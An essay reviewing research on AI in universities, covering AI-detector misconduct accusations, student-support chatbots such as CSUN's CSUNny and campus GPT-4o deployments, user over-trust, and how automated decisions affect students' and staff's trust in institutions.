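Accusations may also damage trust in the institution. Technology Decisions' *Accused of cheating in the age of ChatGPT* describes Tim Gorichanaz's analysis of 49 Reddit posts by accused students, which found frustration, anxiety and growing doubt about whether higher education was still worth having. People who post about an accusation are probably angrier than those who don't, and nobody could check whether they were innocent. Tang, Eaton and Cai (2026) found that accused international students often look for help outside the university, in places where officials are absent and companies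 sell misconduct services. A student who has received only an email from a generic address has little reason to turn to the university first.

### Detectors as a reason to ask

Some British universities are leaving Turnitin, mostly for reasons other than false accusations. *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that Newcastle and Westminster have followed Southampton in deciding not to renew. Southampton and Newcastle objected to contract terms that might let the company use students' work for AI. Westminster mentioned the risk of false positives, but also said that running several submission systems confused students and that the plagiarism checker offered less and less value.

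Universities are replacing detector scores with other evidence. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), a review of the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities, found that they increasingly rely on students' declarations, admissions of guilt and vivas, in which staff question a student about the work. It also found fewer safeguards than student unions might expect. Beth's case shows the danger of relying on admissions.

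The OIA has corrected some decisions. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025) describes an autistic student who received a mark of zero and complained that the detector was biased against their writing style. The OIA found that the university had not properly considered the student's essay plans, and the university then decided there had been no misconduct. In another case, an MBA student used a detector to argue that AI had written part of the feedback on a dissertation. The university replied that detectors did not give conclusive and reliable results, and the OIA agreed.

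Still, students can use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little effort of their own, according to research published in November by England's regulator and Advance HE and cited in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026). The University of Sydney has never given its staff a detector. It allows AI in open assignments and uses supervised assessments to check what students have learned. This removes most of the need to establish who wrote an essay, but a university can't redesign all its courses at once.

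Staff still suspect students of using AI after a university switches off its detector. ACU students were still complaining online about AI accusations in September 2025, six months after the university had dropped the tool. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had identified as AI-written. If one essay were picked at random from each half, the officers' ratings would correctly identify which one GPTZero had flagged about 70% of the time. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for writing quality and GPTZero's classification. Their office did not screen applications with a detector, so applicants had no score to contest and no hearing.

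The best argument for keeping a good detector as a prompt for further inquiry is that it is likely to pick out AI-written work more accurately than a tired marker's instinct, and the university can measure its errors beforehand. The University of Kansas's *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* advises instructors to treat a score as a reason to gather more information, and Turnitin also recommends a conversation. For that to work, the lecturer has to speak to the student before making an allegation, and the university has to pay for the time and release the student's results in the meantime. The conversation also has to happen soon. In one case that the OIA upheld, the university had relied too heavily on a viva that, the student complained, took place some time after the essay was submitted.

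## University chatbots and the students who rely on them

A chatbot's answer usually goes straight to the student, who is then the only person in a position to check it, whereas a lecturer sees an AI detector's score before the student hears about it. In a four-year trial at California State University, Northridge (CSUN), a chatbot's reminders got students to register for classes sooner but did not improve their grades or keep more of them enrolled. Because the students also had the usual support, the trial provides little evidence about replacing staff with chatbots. There is less evidence on whether users trust chatbots too much. At a German university, people who used both the university's own chatbot and ChatGPT noticed fewer errors in the university's chatbot, although tests did not clearly show that it was more accurate.

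### From a text message to a stored answer

Northridge is a public university in Los Angeles with about 37,000 students, about half of whom have received federal grants for low-income students. It adopted its chatbot, CSUNny, in 2018, partly to reduce "summer melt", in which students accept a place but never turn up. LAist's *CSUN Is Using A Bot To Get Freshmen To Show Up* reported that the university had lost 1,523 incoming students, or 23%, this way the year before.

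Mata, Russell and Page (2026), in *Scaling student support with conversational artificial intelligence*, describe how CSUNny works. Russell works for the university. CSUNny sends reminders by text message, and students can text back or ask a question at any time. The software compares each question with a knowledge base of questions and answers that university staff and the supplier, Mainstay, wrote in advance. If one of the stored answers is likely enough to be right, the software sends it immediately. Otherwise it passes the question to a member of staff, who replies to the student. The question and the reply then go into the knowledge base, so the next student who asks gets an instant answer.

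A chatbot can probably send a stored answer to a student who asks when registration closes. If she asks whether she can register while waiting for a transcript from a college abroad, it may find no good match, and someone in the office then has to work out the answer.

The chatbot sends only stored answers, which limits the ways it can go wrong. It can send the wrong answer or an outdated one. A reply that was right for one student may also mislead another whose circumstances differ, unless staff reword it before storing it. But staff can read every answer the chatbot can give, and correcting an answer once fixes it for everyone who asks later.

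### Four years of reminders

The trial covered the first-year students who entered in 2018 and 2019. The university randomly assigned 4,361 of them to receive the chatbot's messages and 4,347 to a control group, and the researchers followed both groups for four academic years. The table shows the main results, adjusted for students' background and earlier grades. The registration rows cover only students who were the intended recipients of a particular reminder. Early Start is a summer programme in mathematics and writing that some new students have to take.

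| Outcome | Control group | Effect of the chatbot in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Registered for classes by 16 August 2018 | 31.5% | +34.1 (3.9) |
| Registered for classes by 15 September 2018 | 97.7% | +2.2 (0.8) |
| Registered for Early Start by 7 June 2018 | 11.9% | +11.5 (2.8) |
| Registered for Early Start by 22 June 2018 | 20.4% | +20.2 (3.2) |
| Enrolled in the eighth semester | 67.6% | +0.4 (1.0) |
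| Graduated within four years | 19.0% | +0.5 (0.8) |

By mid-August, roughly two weeks after the reminder, about two-thirds of the students who got it had registered, compared with under a third of those who didn't. A month later nearly everyone in the control group had registered too, so the reminder mostly changed when students registered. Registering earlier still matters if popular classes fill up. The Early Start results stop in June, so we can't tell whether the control group caught up there too.

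Grades did not change either. After eight semesters the difference in cumulative grade average was about a hundredth of a point on a four-point scale. The trial was large enough to make these null results informative, although the confidence interval for graduation includes a gain of about two percentage points. The trial may also have understated the chatbot's effect, because the university gave the chatbot to nearly all its other continuing students in March 2020, and people in the control group may have heard about the messages from friends.

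The trial could not measure whether CSUNny reduced summer melt. Everyone in the analysis had enrolled for the first semester, so the students who never turned up are missing from it.

### Few replies, few opt-outs

Mata and colleagues conclude that students remained receptive to the chatbot. No more than 4% opted out in any year. Among campaigns that invited a reply and received at least one, an average of about 5% of recipients replied. But a check-in before one spring semester drew replies from nearly 46% of recipients, and surveys about students' plans to return in the autumn drew about 45%.

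The researchers count staying subscribed as a form of engagement because a student can read a reminder and act on it without replying. This is reasonable for a message about a deadline. But ignoring a text is even easier than opting out, so a low opt-out rate is weak evidence that students value the service. A message in April 2023 gave a slightly better test because it told newly admitted students that they could opt out. A couple of hundred did, about 2% of those who received it. Most students evidently did not mind the texts, even if few wanted to talk.

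The university also targeted fewer of its campaigns over time. In 2018–19, 30 of its 82 campaigns (36%) went only to the students to whom they applied, such as those who had not yet registered. By 2022–23, 6% of 61 campaigns did. Targeting was difficult mainly because different offices held the data. To remind students about the federal financial aid form, for instance, the financial aid office had to list everyone who had not filed it and send the list to the registrar's office, which then passed the relevant names to the chatbot team. Staff found this hard to sustain. The pandemic also gave them more announcements that concerned everyone.

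The four-year result is harder to interpret because the large effects came from two targeted campaigns in the first year, after which the university nearly stopped sending messages of that kind. The null results for grades and graduation therefore mostly reflect general announcements. Drawing on two experiments with 13,657 and 11,561 students, Page, Meyer and colleagues hypothesise in *Conditions Under Which College Students Can be Responsive to Text-based Nudging* that text outreach works best when it comes from a source students trust, concerns a well-defined task and goes only to those who need it. By that standard, CSUNny became less useful as it reached more people, though the trial can't confirm this. The university could supply evaluation data for only two targeted campaigns, so nobody knows whether the financial aid reminders worked.

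### An extra channel

The control group received the university's usual emails and course-platform messages, while the treatment group received these and had access to the chatbot. Nobody lost access to an adviser or an enquiry desk, so the trial measured the benefit of adding a chatbot to existing services. A university couldn't cite the result as evidence that closing its enquiry desk would leave students no worse off.

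Earlier trials have the same limit. Campus Technology's *Using AI Chatbots to Freeze ‘Summer Melt’ in Higher Ed* (2017) reports that Georgia State University introduced its chatbot, Pounce, in April 2016 to half of more than 7,000 newly admitted students, while the other half got the standard email and post. Among students who had committed to the university, those with the chatbot were 3.3 percentage points more likely to enrol on time. In *Are Artificially Intelligent Conversational Chatbots Uniformly Effective in Reducing Summer Melt?* (2021), White, Gehlbach and colleagues tested a chatbot with 4,442 students at a four-year university and found that it helped them with financial aid and improved first-year enrolment. These are useful results for a cheap service, but they concern reminders and don't show how well a chatbot handles a student's problem when there is no one else to ask.

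Northridge also still needed staff to run its chatbot. A communications specialist in the registrar's office wrote every campaign, others monitored the replies and updated the knowledge base, and several offices supplied data. The software spared staff from answering common questions repeatedly, but Mata and colleagues do not report how many hours that saved. Testing whether a chatbot can replace staff would take a different study design, such as sending half of a university's enquiries to a chatbot first and half directly to staff, then counting the missed deadlines and unresolved problems in each group.

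### The same model under a university logo

Over-trust is a separate question from whether a chatbot's reminders work. In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) asked whether people judge a chatbot differently when their university provides it. They surveyed 526 students and employees at a German university that had introduced its own chatbot at the end of 2024. The chatbot was a general-purpose assistant that did not specialise in fees or enrolment, and people used it mainly to write and improve texts and look up information.

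The university's chatbot ran by default on GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that also powered ChatGPT at the time. The university had added its logo and colours, shown users how much of their monthly allowance remained, and set the software to give more predictable answers, but it had not trained the model further. ChatGPT always displayed a reminder that it could make mistakes, whereas the university's version had a warning only on the login page.

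The main comparison uses the 116 people who regularly used both systems. They rated each on a five-point scale.

| | University's chatbot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 |
| Errors noticed (agreement that the chatbot makes things up) | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Own caution about errors | 4.18 | 4.13 |
| Wrong answers in the researchers' test of 50 questions | 25 | 19 |

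The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant, but higher trust is not necessarily over-trust. The university excluded chats from AI training and processed data under European privacy law, so users had good reason to worry less about privacy. The ratings of errors are better evidence of over-trust, because the university's chatbot had no evident advantage in avoiding errors.

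The researchers' tests leave it unclear whether the two systems differed in accuracy. The 50 questions concerned subjects on which many people hold false beliefs, and a gap of six wrong answers could easily be due to chance. In a second test, both systems had to recognise false answers among 10,000 examples, and the university's chatbot did slightly better, with 71.9% correct against 70.1%. Hannig and colleagues suggest that the university's version may have made more errors, but the safer conclusion is that it probably made about as many and that users noticed fewer of them.

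The researchers think that the university's branding and the missing warning made people less alert, but they can't establish this because they didn't assign users to one design or the other. People also used the university's chatbot mostly for work and study, but used ChatGPT for private purposes as well. Although the survey asked only about work and study, errors they noticed in private use could have affected their ratings of ChatGPT. Differences in how often people used each system did not explain the result.

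Users said they were equally careful with the university's chatbot and ChatGPT, but this is self-reported, and the three questions about caution didn't fit together well as a measure. When the researchers compared people who used only the university's chatbot with people who used only ChatGPT, the difference in trust disappeared, although the difference in errors noticed remained. The 116 people who used both included proportionally more staff than the full sample, so their answers are not specifically about students.

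People who trusted the university more also trusted its chatbot more, but they trusted ChatGPT more too, and the study found no clear difference between the two relationships. The researchers suggest that some people are more trusting in general.

### Friendliness and reliance

Students may also rely on a chatbot for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In *Understanding human-AI trust in education*, Pitts and Motamedi (2025) surveyed 229 undergraduates about chatbots for learning support and distinguished two kinds of trust. Human-like trust, which one might place in a tutor, is the belief that the chatbot is capable, well-meaning and honest. System-like trust, which one might place in a spreadsheet, is the belief that it works reliably and helps with the task.

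Human-like trust and system-like trust both predicted what students thought of the chatbot. Human-like trust better predicted their willingness to depend on it ("trusting intention"), while system-like trust better predicted whether they found it useful and meant to keep using it. The data come from a single survey, so they can't establish that one attitude caused another. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot's friendly manner could make students more willing to depend on it without improving its answers.

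Northridge intended CSUNny to be a friendly embodiment of its administration, and staff varied the wording of messages partly to make the chatbot seem more human. One text from 2020 mentioned "my human helpers", who were working from home. A human-sounding tone does little harm when the message is a registration date that staff have checked. It is more worrying when the chatbot gives wrong answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information, participants agreed with a warm chatbot more often specifically when it was wrong.

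### Checking a wrong answer

No published experiment seems to have given students a wrong answer about a fee or a deadline, apparently from their own university's chatbot, and recorded whether they checked it before acting. This would be the most direct test of over-trust. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier experiments on other tasks, including buying a car, looking up medical information, diagnosing patients, consulting work and answering quiz questions.

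Several of these studies find that people often keep a wrong answer. In the first study of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times, and the participant's final answer matched it in nine of those cases, though 13 cases are too few for a reliable rate. Some participants became more confident after ChatGPT gave the same answer several times, which is poor evidence because the software can repeat a mistake. One participant noticed inconsistencies in its statements, asked three more rounds of questions and got the right answer.

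Giving people the means to check doesn't solve the problem. In *The Decision to Verify*, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some just asked the same chatbot again. Others compared sources but started from the chatbot's answer because they had seen it first. The Greek teachers similarly started from a mark already on the page when they corrected it.

*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) concludes, more reassuringly, that students did not over-rely on AI in 315 conversations in which they used ChatGPT during a quiz. In 46 of these, a student ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly, which is a form of algorithm aversion. In only 13 did a student follow an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer. But this comparison depends heavily on how often ChatGPT was wrong, because students could only follow incorrect advice when it gave some. In nine conversations, a student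 rejected incorrect advice and answered correctly. On these figures, students were not especially good at spotting the errors that did occur.

It is hard to say whether students would do better with administrative answers. A deadline is easier to check than a medical claim, since the right date is usually on a web page, and a student who could lose her place has more reason to look it up than someone doing a quiz. But many students ask a chatbot to avoid searching, and they would lose most of that benefit if they checked every answer against the handbook. My guess is that students check answers that surprise them and accept those that sound normal, which would make a plausible but wrong deadline the most dangerous kind of error.

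### When the software writes the answer

Chatbots with stored answers often fail, but a student who gets no useful answer at least knows that she has to ask someone else. Marios Kremantzis of the University of Bristol and two colleagues studied such a chatbot in two business and economics courses with 299 students. Student Voice AI's *Student-support chatbots* reports that 34 of the 84 students who answered a questionnaire had used it. Of those 34, 44% said they had found everything they wanted, 47% found part of it and 9% found nothing. The study gives two different figures for successful conversations, 59% and 51.3%.

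Generative chatbots replace stored answers with text that a language model writes for each question. Jisc's *Understanding the evolution of AI chatbots* (2025) contrasts them with older chatbots, which match questions to predefined responses. University versions often search official documents and write an answer from the passages they find. They can deal with questions nobody anticipated, but staff can no longer read every possible answer in advance. Two students asking the same question may get different answers, and correcting the web page doesn't guarantee that the next answer will be right. Northridge kept stored answers for this reason and to protect students' personal data.

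A generative chatbot can also apply a rule to an individual, whereas a stored answer can usually only state the rule. *Marcel* (2025) describes an open-source chatbot that its developers deployed at a university in the last weeks of an admissions cycle. The developers discuss a possible answer telling an applicant that only half of her previous courses related to data science and that "you may not be admitted". They would prefer the chatbot to ask what the courses covered and compare the details with the requirements. An applicant who reads the first answer may never apply, and the university would then have turned her away without a reviewer seeing her case.

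The system also sometimes retrieved irrelevant pages for follow-up questions because it searched for documents using only the latest message. If a student asks about the master's in economics and then writes "and the deadline?", the chatbot might give the correct deadline for a different programme, with a genuine link to the source.

*Marcel*'s developers reduced such risks by having the chatbot decline to answer when the university's documents did not support an answer. It declined often, which made it less useful, but its answers stayed closer to the documents, and staff could see from the unanswered questions where the university's website was incomplete. Designers have to build such refusals into a language model because it can produce a fluent reply to almost anything, whereas a stored-answer system has to hand over a question when nothing matches.

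Kremantzis, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a newer pilot at Bristol, which the university lists under generative AI. They put chatbots based on approved teaching materials into the course websites of three units with about 750 registered students. The evaluation draws on 430 anonymous sessions containing 6,722 messages, a survey of 197 students and focus groups with 27. Students mainly used the chatbots to find, check and organise information they would otherwise have had to look for in handbooks, emails and recordings. They also liked being able to ask "obvious" questions they might have hesitated to put to a lecturer.

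Assessment accounted for 43% of the questions the researchers classified. Of students' ratings of the chatbots' individual answers, 67.5% were positive. The share was 81.3% for information about deadlines but only 48.8% for answers about assessments that counted towards the final mark, where a wrong answer could do a student the most harm.

These ratings measure satisfaction, and a student can be satisfied with a wrong answer. If she receives a clear but incorrect deadline, she has no reason to rate the answer poorly until she misses the real one. The pilot's comparison units had no project chatbot, but their students already used ChatGPT and other tools, so the pilot too tested an addition to existing support. Students in the focus groups said that the link with the university made the chatbots more credible, as the German study would suggest. They still wanted current answers with sources.

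### Handing a question to staff

At Northridge the software escalates a question when it can't find a good enough match. This works for unusual questions, but escalation depends on the software's confidence, not on how serious the matter is. If the software matches a question to the wrong answer with high confidence, it does not alert staff, who can then make an omission error, much as Georgia State's advisers can with a student who triggers no alert. Mata and colleagues do not report how often CSUNny escalated questions or how often its automatic answers were wrong. Staff could estimate the error rate by reading a random sample of conversations that the software handled alone.

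A chatbot can also match a question to a stored answer with high confidence and still miss the reason for the question. If a student asks how to withdraw from a course because she lost her job, the stored answer is correct, but her reason may come out only in a conversation, as at Georgia State.

Bristol's students wanted the chatbots to send complex, personal and "marks-critical" questions to staff, and Kremantzis and colleagues plan to escalate high-risk questions. In *AI should support student services, not impersonate them* (Times Higher Education, 2026), Michael Cowling and Joseph Crawford argue that a chatbot should direct a student to human help at any mention of distress or danger, because missing a student at risk is much worse than a false alarm. Their argument is persuasive for emergencies. But if a university applied the same low threshold to every question about money or marks,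 staff might soon be handling most of the conversations again, and the saving that justified the chatbot would shrink.

Students can also escalate a question themselves if they can find a person to ask. Cowling and Crawford want a way to reach staff to be visible at all times, and Student Voice AI recommends testing whether students can reach staff without first completing a chatbot conversation. Escalation by students would catch some cases that the software gets wrong, but only if the student realises that something is wrong.

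Staff also have to be available when a chatbot can't answer. CSUN promises students an answer at any hour but says that a human will step in only "during business hours". About 60% of the sessions in the Bristol pilot took place outside weekday working hours. If CSUN's students behave similarly, many of the questions that CSUNny can't answer arrive when no staff are working. Most of these can wait until the next morning, but a student who texts on Friday evening about a form due on Sunday will have to decide what to do without a reply from staff.

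## What happens to trust when there is no person to talk to

A student who can't reach anyone until Monday may come to think less of her university, even if its chatbot gave her the right answer. Researchers have mostly studied the easier question of whether people would rather have a person or software make a decision. Their evidence comes mainly from surveys and imagined scenarios, in which people prefer software more often than one might expect. The main evidence on whether an automated decision changes what people think of the university itself is a German survey about an imagined rejection. No study seems to have followed students or staff over time to see whether trust falls as a university removes the people they can contact. University staff complain bitterly about losing those contacts, but nobody has measured how this affects their trust.

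### Who should decide

In *Human-AI Decision-Making in Higher Education* (2025), Houghton, Zhai and colleagues at the University of Nottingham asked 94 students and academic staff about four imagined decisions: an admissions decision that considered the whole candidate as well as grades, the marking of a multiple-choice exam, a course timetable and the marking of an essay. They told participants that either an experienced professional or an AI system had made each decision alone. Participants rated the decisions from 1 to 7 on fairness, trustworthiness and how they felt about them, and eight participants also took part in focus groups.

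Participants rated AI as fairer and more trustworthy than a human professional for tasks that mostly apply fixed rules, and felt about equally positive towards both. More surprisingly, they also rated AI as fairer on tasks that need human judgment, although for these tasks they trusted AI and the professional equally and felt less positive about AI. Some worried about nepotism in admissions, while others valued a person's ability to allow for unexpected circumstances and take responsibility for a mistake.

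Participants' one strong reservation was that students would feel "profoundly disrespected" if AI alone assessed their essay or application and no "fellow human" ever saw it. This objection has little to do with accuracy, since a student can believe that software marks more fairly and still want a person to read what she wrote.

*Implications of AI (Un-)Fairness in Higher Education Admissions* (Marcinkowski, Kieslich and colleagues, 2020) reports a June 2019 survey of 304 students at a large German university. The students read how committees fill places on oversubscribed programmes, and how AI could instead analyse applicants' data and recommend whom to accept. On a five-point scale, they agreed more strongly that AI's selection would be fair (3.42, against 2.97 for the committee) and much more strongly that its procedure would be unbiased (4.16 against 2.36).

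The second gap is very large, but it depends on what the researchers asked. They measured procedural fairness with a single statement, "The procedure is unbiased". Lack of bias is only one of the six criteria they list, which also include whether someone can reverse a wrong decision. They did not ask about being heard or receiving reasons, which applicants lose when there is nobody to talk to. AI would also change less in Germany than in some other countries, because most university places there go to the applicants with the best school grades. At an American university where admissions officers read essays and letters, replacing the committee would remove much more human judgment.

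Students may also consider AI fair but not want it to make decisions about them. Kieslich, a member of the same team, and colleagues reported that students in a representative survey at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf largely supported AI in university administration but were critical of AI procedures that made decisions about students.

One possible reason is uniqueness neglect, the worry that a computer will overlook what is distinctive about a person's case. *Algorithmically Controlled Automated Decision-Making and Societal Acceptability* (Grange, 2022) applies this idea to university admissions and distinguishes software that follows published criteria from software that predicts success from past admissions. An applicant might be happy for software to apply a published rule, such as Edith Cowan's rank adjustment, but object to software that predicts her success from how earlier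 students did.

### Whom students ask for help

Students' preferences about help differ from their preferences about decisions, because a student asking for help may not yet know what her problem is. In September 2025, WGU Labs surveyed 545 students at Western Governors University, an American university whose students are mostly working adults. The respondents' average age was almost 36. Seventy-six per cent preferred help from a person when something was complex, and 8% disagreed. Fifty-nine per cent disagreed that feedback from AI was preferable to feedback from instructors, and 20% agreed.

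Students were likely to agree with the statement about complex problems because it described the situation in which a chatbot seems least adequate. They also have to recognise that a problem is complex before they can act on this preference.

A third of the students said they often turned to chatbots such as ChatGPT instead of staff, while 46% said they did not. The answers varied greatly with how much they used AI:

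| | Regular AI users | Occasional users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often turn to chatbots instead of staff | 63% | 24% | 7% |
| Feel more comfortable asking a chatbot than a person | 37% | 21% | 17% |
| Know how to escalate from a bot to a person | 73% | 62% | 59% |

Most regular AI users still preferred an instructor's feedback. The figures don't show that students stop wanting people once they get used to AI, because students who dislike approaching staff may use AI more for that reason. The last row shows a more practical concern. Roughly four in ten students who never used AI did not say they knew how to reach a person.

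WGU Labs also found that 65% trusted the university's staff to use AI ethically and responsibly, and only 10% did not. That is encouraging for the university, but it measures trust in staff who use AI and doesn't show how students would feel if software replaced them.

*High School Students' Views of AI in the College Application Process* (Schiel, 2026) reports a much larger survey, of 4,903 students who had registered for the ACT, an American admissions test. Seventy per cent of those who answered the relevant question at least slightly agreed that AI gives some students an unfair advantage in applying to college. That question was about applicants who use AI. The researchers didn't ask about colleges that use it to choose between applicants, so the survey doesn't show how that use affects students' trust, although people could easily cite it as if it did. Only 6.1% of the students contacted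 responded, and 85% of the respondents reported A or A-minus averages.

Some people have good reasons to prefer software. The Nottingham participants valued its efficiency, consistency and impartiality, and students in the Bristol pilot liked being able to ask a chatbot "obvious" questions without embarrassment. *AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people may consider AI fairer when few of the human decision-makers belong to their own social group. For a student who expects staff to be prejudiced or impatient, having to talk to someone may be a disadvantage.

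### When a person adjusts the AI's decision

A common compromise is to let AI decide and have a person check the result, which in principle gives students both consistency and a human reader. Houghton and colleagues tested how people see this arrangement in a follow-up survey of 75 participants. The survey used the same kinds of scenario but added a version in which AI made the decision and a human expert then "tweaked", "reviewed" or "adjusted" it.

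Participants generally thought a joint decision by a human and AI was less accurate and less trustworthy than one made by a human alone, and they expected to be less satisfied with it. In some cases they also rated it below a decision by AI alone. The paper gives no average ratings, so the differences could be large or trivial.

The two surveys also seem to disagree about AI. In the follow-up, participants probably rated the human above AI wherever they did not rate the joint decision below AI alone. Participants in the earlier survey found AI fairer than the human and at least as trustworthy. Adding the joint decision as a third option may have changed people's answers, or the follow-up may have drawn a different group. Both samples were small, so neither result is strong evidence until someone repeats it.

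Houghton and colleagues suggest that participants may not have understood how a person and AI would work together. The wording of the scenarios probably made this less clear. Someone who "tweaks" a mark may have looked only at the number, but the people who wanted a "fellow human" to see a student's essay presumably wanted that person to read it. The follow-up may therefore have tested something different from what the first group asked for.

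Unclear responsibility may also reduce trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Glessmer (2025) reports that students trusted a teacher who had used AI less than one who had used a teaching assistant, so delegation alone doesn't explain the loss. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to a "legitimacy discount arising from role ambiguity" (quoted in Glessmer, 2025). When a professor grades with AI, a student may not know whose judgment the mark represents. People can trust someone who uses AI for a task even less than an AI that does it alone.

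Schilke and Reimann also tested softer ways of disclosing AI use, including a statement that a human had reviewed the output, but trust still fell. Universities may therefore not reassure students by saying that a member of staff checks every result. But hiding the software is riskier, because trust fell furthest when someone else revealed that a person had used AI.

People who doubt joint decisions may also be right to. The Greek teachers left about half of a harsh marking error in place, so a student has some reason to suspect that a reviewer will not correct much. The Nottingham participants had no such information, and nobody knows whether they shared this suspicion. If they did, evidence that reviewers change wrong marks might persuade them more than a promise of human oversight.

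### From one decision to the whole university

Someone can dislike a decision without losing trust in the institution that made it. Marcinkowski and colleagues tried to connect the two by asking their 304 students to imagine that an AI system had rejected their application. Students said how far they would avoid the university or prefer others that didn't use such a system, and whether they would protest against it, such as by signing a petition. The researchers also scored the reputation of a university that used AI in this way by combining students' responses to four statements, including "It is a university that I trust".

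The table shows how these answers varied with students' views of AI, after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, subject, stage of study and opinions of human committees. Every answer was on a five-point scale.

| Outcome | Change for each extra point of agreement that AI's selection is fair (standard error) | Change for each extra point of agreement that AI's procedure is unbiased (standard error) |
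|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the university | −0.05 (0.07) | −0.13 (0.06) |
| Protesting | −0.35 (0.07) | −0.15 (0.06) |
| The university's reputation | +0.31 (0.05) | +0.04 (0.04) |

Students who thought AI would make fair admissions decisions rated the university's reputation clearly higher and were less inclined to protest. Believing the procedure was unbiased made no detectable difference to how they rated its reputation. Marcinkowski and colleagues conclude that a university concerned about its reputation should focus on the results of its admissions system, because students' views of the procedure seem not to matter.

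That conclusion goes too far, because "The procedure is unbiased" leaves out most of what makes a procedure fair. The weak result for reputation is therefore little evidence of whether students care about being heard. A student who admires technology might also have given high ratings to both AI and a university that uses it, without either opinion causing the other. Students of mathematics and natural sciences were indeed less inclined to protest than other students.

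The results for avoiding the university are weaker still. The researchers stress that only the procedure predicted avoidance, but the two estimates in that row are too close to tell apart. Together, all the factors explained just 4.4% of the differences in avoidance between students. The paper also claims that using AI is enough to drive applicants elsewhere, but the survey can't support this because no student imagined a rejection by a human committee. Some of the survey's statements, such as "I want nothing more to do with the university that rejected me", would describe an applicant's feelings after any refusal.

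*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, found only a handful of studies on the consequences of believing an algorithm is fair or unfair. Later studies seem to have compared human and AI decision-makers more often than they have tested how these beliefs affect protest or a university's reputation.

The best later test used real, though minor, decisions. Esch and colleagues worked with lecturers in 39 courses at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt in Germany. Students ranked topics for presentations or projects, and the lecturer then announced who had got which topic. The procedure was the same in every course, but the researchers randomly assigned each course to hear that either the lecturer or an AI had made the allocation. They also told some courses, but not others, that the process was fair. The final sample was 329 students.

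Students rated fairness, trust, satisfaction and outrage much the same regardless of who they were told had made the decision. The researchers kept collecting data until the results were at least three times as likely if the decision-maker had no effect as if it had one, which is moderate evidence of no effect. The sample of 329 students is also less informative than its size would imply, because students in the same course shared a lecturer and heard the same message.

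Students who liked their topic did, however, have a much better opinion of the process. *For me or against me?*, a separate series of studies, also finds that people's reactions to both AI and human decisions are related to whether the outcome favours them. This might explain why AI does well in surveys that describe it in general terms and badly among people who have just received a low mark. Esch and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Kizilcec in which a detailed explanation of a grading algorithm didn't remove students' distrust when their grade was lower than expected.

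The topic experiment did not test the loss of human contact. It changed who seemed to make the decision, but every student still had a lecturer in the room who announced the allocation and could presumably hear an objection. An applicant who gets an automated refusal from a no-reply address is in a very different position and has much more at stake.

### What people mean by a fair procedure

Psychologists have a reason to expect human contact to affect trust. People tend to accept a bad result more readily if they think the procedure was fair, which researchers call the fair process effect. In this research, a decision can be fair in its result, its procedure, how respectfully someone treats the person concerned, and how well someone explains it. Procedural fairness in the broad sense covers the last three.

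Software can improve one part of this and damage another. Suppose a university replaces an inconsistent committee with a system that applies the same criteria to everyone, and closes the office where applicants could ask about a refusal. Its decisions may become less biased, but applicants lose the chance to explain a gap in their record. Applicants would then report an improvement in a survey about bias, but probably a decline in a survey about whether they felt heard. Such a difference in questions could explain much of the apparent conflict between the German ratings and the Nottingham participants' wish for a "fellow human".

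Fast, consistent answers may make a university look more competent, but students who can never reach a person may doubt that it cares about them. A single survey question about trust would combine these two effects, so the average could stay stable and the university could overlook the change.

The topic experiment casts some doubt on the fair process effect in this setting, because telling students that the process was fair had no effect. But being told that a process is fair is a poor substitute for being able to object to it. A better experiment would keep the software and the decisions the same, and randomly offer some refused applicants a conversation with someone who could reconsider their case.

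### Staff who lose a named contact

The loss of human contact affects staff as well as students. *Administrative burden in Australian universities* (Woelert, Chesters and colleagues, 2026), a study by University of Melbourne researchers, surveyed 350 academics at 37 universities. Most of the systems the academics complained about are ordinary software for forms and requests, so the study is about automation in general and provides little evidence about AI.

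Times Higher Education's *Automated university systems ‘make administrative burden worse’* (2025) reports that academics now use a self-service ticketing system for basic administrative requests. A lecturer who needs help fills in an online form and waits for whoever picks up the request to reply. Lecturers also book travel through a portal and take casual teachers' contracts through several layers of approval. The contracts sometimes come back with fewer hours than the lecturer asked for, and one senior lecturer feared a legal case over underpayment.

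Peter Woelert, the lead author, said he was surprised by how strongly people felt about automated systems. He said that academics who don't know how to use the ticketing system properly take three times as long, and that universities do not appear to measure the extra time. One professor complained that there was "no one in charge; no one to talk to". Another, quoted in Future Campus' *Centralisation and System Upgrades Increase Academic Workload*, described fewer local staff, frequent turnover and a "lack of clarity over who to contact for help". In the survey, 88% strongly agreed that they needed support staff to do their job effectively, and 88% disagreed that their area had enough of them.

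These figures probably exaggerate how unhappy academics are on average. Future Campus, a higher education news site, helped recruit the respondents, and people who feel strongly about administration are more likely to answer a survey about it. The researchers say that dissatisfaction could reflect resistance to change, poor local implementation or deeper flaws.

The effect of the software is also hard to separate from that of staff cuts and restructuring. Woelert and Croucher found that Australian universities had expanded their management ranks while lower-level support roles declined substantially. An academic who can't find anyone to help with a contract may blame the portal, when the reason is that the person who used to handle contracts left and nobody replaced them. The two changes often go together, because a self-service system makes it easier to do without that person.

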